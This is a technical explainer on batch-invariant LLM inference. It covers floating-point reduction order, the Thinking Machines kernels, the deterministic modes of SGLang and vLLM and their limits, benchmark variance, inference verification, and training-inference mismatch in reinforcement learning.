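# Batch-Invariant Inference in vLLM and SGLang after Thinking Machines Lab's Post on Nondeterminism

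## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and how batch-invariant kernels prevent it

Batch-invariant inference makes a large language model's output for a prompt identical, bit for bit, regardless of which other prompts the server is processing. On an ordinary server, a user who sends the same question twice with random sampling turned off can get two answers that match for several sentences and then diverge. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, explained why, and the company also released code that removes the effect. vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, have since added deterministic modes based on the idea.

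### How an inference engine works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one, usually at random, weighted by the scores. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer.

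vLLM and SGLang are inference engines, programs that run a trained model for many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes vLLM as running a loop. At each step, a scheduler selects the requests to run, the model makes one forward pass (one trip through all its layers) over all of them together, and the engine appends the new tokens and clears away finished requests. The requests that share a step form a batch. Batching is efficient because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, however few tokens it processes, and a larger batch lets it process more tokens per read. New requests join and finished ones leave between steps, so the batch size keeps changing.

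The engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one per step. Attention, the part of the model in which each token uses information from earlier ones, needs a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. It may also split a long prompt into chunks and prefill them over several steps, or reuse cached keys and values when several prompts begin with the same tokens.

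The GPU does the arithmetic in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A GPU has many cores, and a kernel is fast only when it uses most of them. When a model is too large for one GPU, engines often use tensor parallelism, splitting each layer across several GPUs that must then add up their partial results.

### Rounding and the order of addition

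Neural networks store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest value. It adds 1000 and 4, gets 1004, and rounds it to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

- (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000
- 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010

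Real formats behave the same way, although they are binary and usually carry more digits. Single precision carries about seven decimal digits, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). When Thinking Machines added four numbers and their negatives, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

Adding up a list of numbers is a reduction, and the order in which a kernel adds them is the reduction order. A program that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors, so rounding can make a server's answers vary only if something changes the reduction order from one run to the next.

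### What changes the order

The usual explanation was concurrency. If a hundred cores each compute part of a sum and add it to a shared total as soon as they finish (an "atomic add"), the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first, which is unpredictable. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) still called the cause controversial and listed floating point, unreliable GPU calculations and the routing inside some models as candidates. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note with the same title as He's post, wrote that he had believed the concurrency explanation "like many others".

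Horace He objects that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. Usually there are enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones. When there aren't, kernels split a sum into parts and combine them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and all thousand results were bitwise identical. The forward pass is therefore already run-to-run deterministic, meaning that the engine returns exactly the same output when it is given exactly the same batch.

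No user controls the whole batch, and the number of rows in it can change the result for any one row. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows, with that row at the top, by the same matrix. The two results for the row differed by as much as 1,669. This is only one or two parts in a million of the running totals, which reach about a billion because the inputs ran up to 1,000 and each output sums 4,096 products. Repeating either multiplication gives the same result every time, so the difference comes from the number of rows.

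The number of rows in a batch matters because kernels adapt to it. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a small example with a two-core GPU and a kernel that sums rows of four numbers. If the batch has only one row, giving the whole row to one core would leave the other idle, so the kernel has each core add one pair of numbers and then adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, both cores have enough to do, so each row goes to a single core, which adds the numbers from left to right. In the three-digit arithmetic from above, a row containing 1000, 4, 4 and 4 sums to 1010 when processed alone, because 1000 + 8 rounds up, but to 1000 when processed with three other rows, because each 4 is rounded away as it is added.

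Production code does this on a larger scale. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, uses an undisclosed cost model to choose a kernel based on the problem's dimensions. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reproduces code from an attention kernel that divides each request's cached tokens into splits and computes the number of splits from the batch size. For long requests, the formula gives 33 splits at a batch size of two and 9 at a batch size of eight. The study examined kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 to which the question of batch dependence applied, 19 depended on the batch in some way.

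The load on the server affects the batch size, which affects the reduction order and therefore the rounding. None of this is random from the engine's side, but the user cannot see or control the load. Thinking Machines notes that servers built on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

A difference in the last digits usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows such a swap at the point where two greedy runs diverge. Every later token depends on the swapped one. For *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again with ordinary batching. In the sample they plot, the two runs commonly match for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most requests have almost no further stretch of matching tokens.

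People who worked on the engines knew much of this before September 2025. vLLM's *Frequently Asked Questions* had warned that changes in batching could change the output. In an SGLang issue thread on GitHub (2024), the contributor cermeng said the varying batch size was the cause and linked to SGLang's *Troubleshooting and Frequently Asked Questions*, where the developers attributed roughly 95% of the variation to batching and the rest to the reuse of cached prompt prefixes. Horace He added a clear argument against the concurrency explanation and a set of kernels that eliminated the variation.

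Thinking Machines states that all the kernels in a forward pass are run-to-run deterministic, but two 2026 papers report exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* reports that a rerun in the same process matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and every position matched when that routine was disabled. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a kernel for compressed weights that uses atomic adds. Switching to a different kernel fixes both problems. Apart from that exception, the second paper found that reruns were bitwise identical as long as the hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs stayed the same. It also found that the content of neighbouring requests never affected a request's output, which fits He's account that the differences come from the size of the batch.

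Mixture-of-experts models can break that last rule. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if an expert accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time, the experts that a token reaches can depend on what else is in the batch. Fixing the order of additions would not prevent this.

### Batch invariance and the properties next to it

Most kernels are run-to-run deterministic, meaning that running the same batch again gives the same outputs. Position invariance is slightly stronger: a request's output must also stay the same when the request moves to another slot in a batch of the same size. Batch invariance further requires that the output stay the same when the batch size and the other requests in the batch change.

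Zhao and colleagues define the last two formally. Let Fₙ be a kernel applied to a batch X of n requests x₁, …, xₙ. The kernel is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ, for all n, m, i and j.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output in any batch, regardless of the batch's size or the request's position in it. It is position-invariant if Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X) for every reordering P of the batch X. Batch invariance implies position invariance, but not the reverse. "Same" means bitwise identical, and Bao and colleagues add the condition that hardware and software stay fixed, so a batch-invariant kernel may still give different bits on another GPU model.

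The term "batch invariance" is not used quite consistently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, defines it as identical output "regardless of its position within a batch", which is literally only position invariance. The report then rejects cuBLAS because it can't provide batch invariance. Since cuBLAS is position-invariant, DeepSeek must mean the stronger property.

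Zhao et al. and Gond et al. each list which common operations have which property, and their lists agree where they overlap. In the table, "all-reduce" is the operation that adds up the partial results from several GPUs.

| Operation | Position-invariant | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (cuBLAS) | yes | no |
| RMSNorm (engines' default kernels) | yes | no |
| Attention, cached tokens split among cores | no | no |
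| Attention, no split | yes | yes |
| All-reduce in a ring | no | no |
| All-reduce in a fixed tree | yes | yes |

Thinking Machines mentions a matrix multiplication technique called stream-k, which balances the load by splitting the sums differently for different parts of the output. Unlike the matrix multiplication in cuBLAS, it therefore loses position invariance as well as batch invariance.

### The three kernel designs

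Thinking Machines did not need to change operations that handle each number separately, such as adding two vectors entry by entry, because they involve no long sums. RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention do involve long sums, so they needed batch-invariant kernels. In these kernels, the reduction order for a given request must not depend on the batch size, though it may depend on other things, such as the length of the vector.

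RMSNorm divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, which requires a sum over the vector. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each row (one token's vector) to a single core. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several in turn, and the order of summation within a row stays the same. If there are fewer rows than cores, an ordinary kernel would split rows to use the spare cores. The batch-invariant kernel leaves those cores idle, on the reasoning that a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

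In a matrix multiplication, each output entry is a sum of products along a shared dimension, K. Kernels divide the output into tiles and assign each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. With 128 by 128 tiles, a 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles, so 50 of the 114 cores on each H100 GPU that Gond and colleagues used would be idle. Kernels normally avoid this with split-K, which changes the reduction order by having several cores share each sum. The order can also change because the GPU's special matrix units have instructions for several tile sizes, which may add in different orders internally, and ordinary kernels switch to a smaller size when the batch is small.

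Thinking Machines compiled one configuration, without split-K, and used it for every shape. This slows small batches the most, but the loss is acceptable because split-K helps most when both output dimensions are small, and in a language model one of them, the model's width, is usually large.

Attention is harder because the sum runs over the earlier tokens of the sequence, and engines split sequences in different ways. The thousandth token of a text may be processed in prefill, with nothing in the cache, or in decode, with 999 tokens cached. Its reduction order must be the same in both cases. Some kernels process cached and new tokens separately, which changes the order. For example, with 32-token blocks, 80 cached tokens fill three blocks and 48 new ones fill two, with the last block of each partly full. Processed together, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. Engines can prevent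 this difference by writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads them in the same layout.

During decode, each request adds only one new token, so there is little work to divide among the cores, but the cache behind that token may be very long. Leaving cores idle, as in RMSNorm, would be too slow here, so the kernel has to split the sum over the cached tokens. The usual method calculates how many splits will fill the GPU and divides the cache evenly. With 1,000 cached tokens and four splits, each core takes 250. In a busier batch, the kernel might use two splits of 500, which changes the rounding.

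Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split rather than the number of splits. At a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens make three splits of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 regardless of the batch, and a longer cache gets more splits. Always using four splits would not be enough, because the boundaries would still move with the length of the text. If the engine handled that same token in a longer chunk that brought the text to 1,200 tokens, each of the four splits would be 300 tokens long instead of 250.

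All of this concerns sums inside one GPU. Thinking Machines did not discuss sums across GPUs, but *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines them. Tensor parallelism splits some matrices so that each GPU computes its own part of the output, and the GPUs don't need to add their results together. It splits others along K, so each GPU holds a partial sum, and the number of GPUs determines where the full sum is divided. Moving a model from four GPUs to eight can therefore change its answers even with batch-invariant kernels.

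### The Feynman experiment and the released code

To see how much ordinary inference varies, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text begins to name Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That split accounts for only two versions, so most of the 80 must have diverged later.

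With the batch-invariant kernels switched on, all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is strong evidence about the cause, because changing the kernels was enough to remove all the variation. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so limits on the experts' capacity evidently played no part here. The test used only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't show how often other prompts diverge.

Thinking Machines published batch-invariant-ops, a library of kernels that replace standard PyTorch operators (four of them, by Bao and colleagues' count) with little change to the surrounding program. It also released a demonstration of vLLM in a deterministic mode, which Willison describes as running the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In the company's own timing, this setup took 42 seconds at best for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26. The company also used exact reproducibility to stabilise a reinforcement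 learning run. The release did not include the complete attention design, because fixed-size splits required changes inside FlexAttention, the PyTorch attention component that the demonstration used. Thinking Machines promised to contribute those changes later.

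## The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, and what they make reproducible

On 22 September 2025, twelve days after the Thinking Machines post, the LMSYS blog post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang with its own batch-invariant attention. The mode arrived in version 0.5.3, and the flag `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns it on. vLLM had basic support for deterministic inference by late October.

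### SGLang's attention kernels and prompt chunks

SGLang took its matrix multiplication, mean and log-softmax kernels from the Thinking Machines library, but its developers had to adapt attention separately for three of the attention libraries, or backends, it can run on. For FlashInfer they fixed the size of each split, as Thinking Machines had proposed, and for Triton they did the same in decode. For FlashAttention 3 they set the number of splits to one, so the kernel never divides a request's cache among cores. This is the simplest way to fix the reduction order, but it gives up the parallelism that fixed-size splits were meant to preserve. According to SGLang's current documentation, FlashAttention 3 is the default in deterministic mode on H100-class and older Nvidia GPUs, which means many users run attention without splitting.

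Fixed splits also constrain how the engine cuts up long prompts. Suppose prompts A and B, each 6,000 tokens long, arrive together, the engine prefills at most 8,192 tokens per step, and the split size is 2,048. Each prompt should form splits of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. The ordinary scheduler takes all of A and the first 2,192 tokens of B, which cover B's first split and 144 tokens of its second. The kernel then handles the second split in two pieces, and where the break falls depends on the length of A. If A had 5,000 tokens, the break would come 1,144 tokens into the split. In deterministic mode, the scheduler cuts prompts only at multiples of the split size. It stops B after 2,048 tokens, leaves room for 144 tokens unused, and processes the second split whole in the next step.

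SGLang's deterministic mode works with CUDA graphs, which let the GPU replay a recorded series of kernel launches as one. It also works with SGLang's radix cache, which reuses cached prompt prefixes. At first only FlashAttention 3 supported this reuse in deterministic mode. Triton now does too, but FlashInfer does not. At launch the mode covered only dense models (those without experts) on one or two GPUs. Two GPUs were safe because adding two partial results in either order gives the same rounded sum.

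LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B on all three backends, with 50 trials per test. The tests varied the batch size, mixed long and short prompts, and batched prompts that shared prefixes of different lengths. In deterministic mode, every test gave only one distinct output for the same prompt. In normal mode, most tests gave several, and the highest count was 18, on FlashInfer with a 2,048-token prefix.

### Seeded sampling above temperature 0

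Batch-invariant kernels make the scores reproducible. At temperature 0 that settles the output, but most applications sample at random, and reinforcement learning has to, because it learns by comparing different answers to the same prompt. PyTorch's usual sampling function gives results that depend on the batch, even with a fixed seed. SGLang replaced it with one built on Gumbel noise. For each token i in the vocabulary, with score ℓᵢ, the sampler draws a noise value gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature T it then picks

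t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ).

This selects each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5 and draw noise of 0.1 and 0.9 at temperature 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the second token is chosen. With different noise, the first could be chosen. SGLang computes the noise from the request's seed with a hash function, so repeating a request with the same seed produces the same noise and, if the scores are also the same, the same token.

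SGLang's default seed in deterministic mode is 42, so a user who wants ten different answers to one prompt has to send ten different seeds. The user can later regenerate any of those answers by sending its seed again. SGLang also accepts seeds with the mode switched off. The seed then fixes the sampling noise, but the token scores still vary with the batch, so the choice between nearly tied tokens can still change.

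*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in this scheme when it batched seeded requests with others in SGLang's deterministic mode. The seeded outputs changed in all 20 cases where another request in the batch was greedy or used top-p (sampling only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p). They stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone. The mode was batch-invariant in the paper's temperature-0 tests, so the fault probably lies in the sampler rather than the model's kernels. This doesn't affect a training job that samples all its requests with the same temperature and no other sampling settings, but users of a shared server can't rely on seeds to reproduce outputs if they each choose their own settings.

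### vLLM's batch-invariant mode

Setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 before starting the engine turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a tracking issue opened on 23 October 2025, credits the Thinking Machines post as the basis, and the method is also the same. PyTorch keeps a table of which kernel to run for each operator, and vLLM overwrites the entries for operators that involve long sums. It also sets the number of attention splits to one and restricts the libraries that it doesn't replace.

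Xin and colleagues list what each mode changed in the versions they ran, vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 development version of SGLang. In the table, NCCL is Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs.

| Operation | SGLang, deterministic mode | vLLM, deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (FlashAttention 3) | one split | one split; separate handling of shared prefixes off |
| Matrix multiplication | batch-invariant kernels | Triton kernel for linear layers; cuBLAS without split-K |
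| All-reduce | NCCL tree, fixed channels | NCCL tree, one channel |
| Experts | one fixed configuration | one fixed configuration; unsupported kernels refused |
| Other sums | log-softmax, mean, RMSNorm | the same, plus softmax |
| Sampling | PyTorch code | unchanged |

Xin and colleagues also gave both modes a stricter test than the one in SGLang's launch post. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each spread over four GPUs. In each of up to 26 comparisons, they ran a request twice and compared the bits of its first 16 log-probabilities, which reveals changes too small to alter the text. Between runs, they changed the neighbouring requests, the request's position or the share of its prompt already in the cache, or they changed nothing. Both modes were batch-invariant on both models. Standard SGLang failed 9 comparisons on Llama and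 5 on Qwen, and standard vLLM failed 19 on Llama and 2 on Qwen. Xin and colleagues had little reason to be lenient, because they were presenting a faster rival to these modes.

vLLM's coverage has grown a good deal. In an earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for the mode, the developers required an Nvidia GPU of the H100 generation or later and listed 18 tested models. In the November 2026 edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, they also support the older A100 generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel's, and list more than 40 models, including vision-language ones. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, has dropped off the list without explanation. SGLang's mode has spread in the same way, to mixture-of-experts models and to chips from AMD, Intel and Huawei.

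The developers have also begun to restore optimizations they had first disabled. vLLM's deterministic mode used to turn off its custom all-reduce, which is faster than NCCL's. The mode now leaves it on and adds the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order. On recent Nvidia GPUs with tuned settings for the model, the tile size in matrix multiplication again depends on the batch size, which is safe only if every permitted tile size gives the same rounding. The developers still label the feature beta, and their tracking issue lists prefix caching and speculative decoding (where a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check) as "nice to have".

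The tracking issue doesn't list the FlexAttention changes that Thinking Machines had promised. vLLM's FlexAttention code supports the mode by fixing the kernel's block sizes at 16, a different setting from the fixed split size in the post. The promised changes may have gone into PyTorch itself, but the vLLM and SGLang developers didn't wait for them.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both modes guarantee bitwise-identical output only within one deployment. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same output after a change of GPU model, software version or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, tensor-parallel size, so anyone who wants to repeat a result has to keep all three the same, along with the prompt and the seed. Changing the attention backend probably voids the guarantee too, since the backends divide the cache differently.

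Certain 8-bit formats make results depend on the batch regardless of the order of addition, because they scale all the activations in a batch by one shared factor computed from that batch. A request with unusually large values then changes how the engine rounds the values in other requests. Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant serving in such a format needs either a separate factor for each token or a constant one. vLLM's documentation warns that under tensor parallelism, the engine can switch between two all-reduce methods as the batch size changes if the size of the data that the GPUs exchange isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. All the models on the tested list meet this requirement.

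Mistakes in coverage are harder to foresee. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a set of notes by a vLLM contributor, documents one on Nvidia's L4, a smaller data-centre GPU. The test ran the same prompt through two copies of vLLM at temperature 0. One copy used speculative decoding, so the large model checked four tokens at a time, and the other produced one token per step. With batch invariance on, the outputs should have matched. They matched in all 20 runs on A100 GPUs, but the test failed intermittently on L4s, where the outputs first differed at token 81 in one run and token 33 in another.

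The contributor traced the model's operations one by one and found two gaps. The last matrix multiplication, which turns the model's final vector into scores for the vocabulary, went through separate code that never checked the environment variable, so it still ran on cuBLAS. After the contributor fixed that, the test failed again. The second gap was in RMSNorm. PyTorch's compiler (torch.compile) generates its own kernels, which bypass the operator table where vLLM installs its replacements. vLLM's batch-invariance tests had missed this because on L4s they ran with the compiler off. The test passed consistently once the contributor closed both gaps, which is good evidence that the gaps had caused the failures. However, the RMSNorm fix changed only the settings of that one test, and the contributor moved the general problem to a new issue.

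vLLM's developers had been more confident earlier. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* they wrote that the engine maintains batch invariance with torch.compile. The current documentation says that, on recent Nvidia GPUs (the L4's generation included) with tuned settings for the model, the mode now runs without the compiler. The stated reason is to let tile sizes follow the batch, but the change also avoids the path that failed. The episode is a reason to treat the list of tested models as part of the guarantee, and to run the engines' test scripts on any combination of model, GPU and settings that isn't on it.

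### Repeating a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses (rollouts), a program scores them, and a trainer updates the weights. A one-token difference in one early rollout changes the update, which changes every later rollout. Two runs of the same experiment therefore drift apart, and a researcher who changes one setting can't tell the setting's effect from the drift.

SGLang's developers worked with the team behind slime, an open-source framework for this kind of training, to remove the drift. They trained Qwen3-8B twice with sampling above temperature 0, and the two runs produced identical curves. Deterministic rollouts were enough to make the first iterations match. Matching whole runs took several further settings on the trainer's side, which LMSYS lists:

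- FlashAttention 2 in place of version 3, for a deterministic backward pass (the computation of the weight updates)
- `--deterministic-mode` in Megatron, the training library
- `NCCL_ALGO=Ring`, `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` and `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8`
- PyTorch's switch for deterministic algorithms

The trainer needs its own settings because training, unlike the forward pass, commonly uses atomic adds. Thinking Machines names the backward pass of attention as the one common case in language models. The trainer can use a ring all-reduce, which is not batch-invariant, because it needs only run-to-run determinism. Once the rollouts are identical, it receives the same batches in the same order every time. slime's *Reproducibility* includes a script that repeats the exercise with a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems, which is small enough for other groups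 to check.

These settings make two runs give the same results, but they don't ensure that the trainer and the inference engine compute the same probability for a token.

### How much benchmark scores move

Xin and colleagues measured how server load affects an evaluation. They ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, through SGLang at temperature 0, varying only the number of concurrent requests, from 8 to 64 to all 1,319. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on standard SGLang, the response text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. In deterministic mode, no text changed on either model.

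Qwen scored 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01% at the three loads, a range of only four problems, because most of the changed answers cancelled out. The deterministic mode scored 93.63%, and each of these figures has a statistical uncertainty of about ±1.3 points. Batch invariance is therefore of little benefit to anyone who only wants an average score on a benchmark of this size. It helps more with comparing individual answers, for example to find which problems a new version of a model has started to get wrong. On standard SGLang, up to 33 of these new errors could be effects of the load.

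Scores vary more on small benchmarks with long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (an earlier title of the paper cited above for its near-tied tokens), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of GPU type (two), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They used BF16, the usual 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, compared with about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. Two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

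A deterministic mode would remove only part of this variation, because the 12 setups also differ in the type and number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues tried higher precision instead. In FP32, the 32-bit format, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and to 0.12 points on MATH500. Higher precision makes near ties rarer on any hardware but doesn't eliminate them, whereas batch invariance fully removes one cause of variation without affecting the others. To save memory, they also built LayerCast, a patch for vLLM that stores weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. For most evaluations, they recommend the simpler method of sampling several times at a non-zero temperature and reporting the mean with error bars.

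The choice of engine can matter more than either. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares four engines on GSM8K at a batch size of 4. Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by at most 0.22 points across the engines, but those of the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by up to 4.55 points. The DeepSeek model scored 74.07% on LMDeploy and between 78.38% and 78.62% on SGLang, vLLM and the transformers library. Turning on one engine's deterministic mode would not remove a gap like that between engines.

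### Checking someone else's inference

A customer who pays for a certain model can't tell whether the provider is running that model or a cheaper, compressed version of it. Regulators may have similar questions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of the pipeline have to be deterministic to meet a given governance requirement, and what the trade-offs are.

Exact reproducibility allows the simplest kind of audit. *DiFR* explains that if the model, the implementation and the device are fixed, the verifier can run the request again and check that the result is identical. The check can also be faster than the original request, because the verifier already has the answer and can feed prompt and answer together through prefill, which often processes tokens three to five times faster than generation. For the bits to match, prefill and decode have to round the same way,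 and the batch-invariant attention kernels were designed for this. But providers use different GPUs and their own modified engines, and few would adopt a verifier's exact setup.

Other methods therefore accept small numerical differences. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a compact record of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, and the verifier recomputes them and checks that they are close. The record takes less than a thousandth of the storage needed to record the values directly. In its own experiments, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *DiFR*, however, reports that TOPLOC's single threshold misses subtler changes such as quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits). Its more basic objection is that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, and submit a valid record, because the record doesn't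 show how the tokens were chosen.

DiFR's main method closes that loophole with seeded sampling. The provider and verifier agree on a seed, which determines the Gumbel noise. At each position, the verifier computes the noisy total for every candidate token and subtracts the returned token's total from the highest total. In the earlier example, with totals of 2.1 and 2.4, returning the first token would give a difference of 0.3. Honest providers match the verifier on more than 98% of tokens, and their mismatches come from near ties, where the difference is small. The differences, averaged over 300 tokens, separated a model quantized to 4 bits from the genuine one almost perfectly.

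Tolerating ordinary noise can make small changes harder to detect, though. When the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, the noise for Qwen3-30B-A3B was large enough that DiFR had trouble detecting a provider that had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much better when the provider and verifier both used H200s.

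## Why on-policy reinforcement learning needs matching numbers

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. Learning is on-policy when the rollouts come from the same policy that the trainer is updating. The simplest method, REINFORCE, gives each rollout y a reward R and moves the weights in the direction

R · ∇ log p(y),

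averaged over many rollouts. Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives the whole response, and ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that makes the response more likely. The average points towards higher rewards only if p itself produced the rollouts.

In practice, an inference engine samples the rollouts because it generates text quickly. A trainer, such as Megatron or PyTorch's FSDP, then runs the same tokens through its own copy of the model to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so the engine samples from a distribution, q, that differs slightly from the trainer's. This training-inference mismatch makes the learning off-policy, because the trainer updates its model using responses sampled from q instead of from its own distribution.

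### How small gaps add up

Engines and trainers work with log-probabilities (natural logarithms of probabilities), so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the trainer's log-probability for every token is 0.001 higher than the engine's, which makes each token's probability 0.1% higher. Over 1,000 tokens the gaps add up to 1, so the trainer's probability for the response is e¹, or about 2.7, times the engine's. This factor, p(y)/q(y), is the importance ratio. If the gaps had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would typically be within about 3% of 1.

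KL divergence measures the mismatch as the mean of log q − log p over tokens sampled from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A small average mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer can hide large gaps on single tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduces a test engine called VeXact, traces one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a maths problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine produced "that", while the trainer, with the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same log-probability in both. Mixture-of-experts models have more of these outliers because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert.

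### Reproducible rollouts are only half of it

Two training runs can match each other exactly, as slime's did, even if both contain the same mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine. To remove that mismatch, the trainer must compute the same bits as the engine.

Batch-invariant kernels make matching numbers possible because they round the same way whether the inference engine is generating one token at a time or the trainer is processing the finished response in one pass. The trainer can then use the engine's kernels for its forward pass, but developers have to write a backward pass for each kernel because inference kernels don't include one.

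In November 2025, the developers of vLLM and the training framework TorchTitan made the numbers match between training and inference. They checked every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's fused operations (kernels that combine several steps) into the trainer, and wrote the backward passes in ordinary PyTorch. They still had two copies of the model code and warned that a slight change to either would bring the mismatch back.

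### Experiments with exact matching

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL model on BigMath, a set of maths problems, with rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss and KL divergence spiked around step 318. When the trainer and engine matched bit for bit, the KL divergence stayed at 0 and training ran smoothly. Training also ran smoothly with importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the importance ratio, though the KL divergence was about 0.001. The mismatch can evidently ruin a run, but this experiment doesn't show that exact matching trains better than a correction.

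In the TorchTitan experiment, Qwen3-1.7B trained on GSM8K for 100 steps. The matched run reached a higher reward in fewer steps than a run whose engine and trainer used different kernels. It was also 2.4 times slower, so it may not have improved faster in wall-clock time.

The most careful test compares standard vLLM with ByteDance's VeXact, which runs the same model code as FSDP, uses batch-invariant kernels, and never splits attention over the cached tokens. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems using REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no built-in safeguards that might mask the mismatch. Responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long, and validation used AIME 2024. The vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined, with its validation reward falling from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

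GRPO, a more common method, makes several updates per batch. It divides each token's current probability by its probability at sampling time, and it clips (stops rewarding) changes beyond a set limit. The trainer can either recompute the old probability or use the one from the inference engine. In runs with Qwen3-1.7B, neither choice was stable with standard vLLM. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the engine's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93, and training was also stable with two other random seeds and on a small Llama model.

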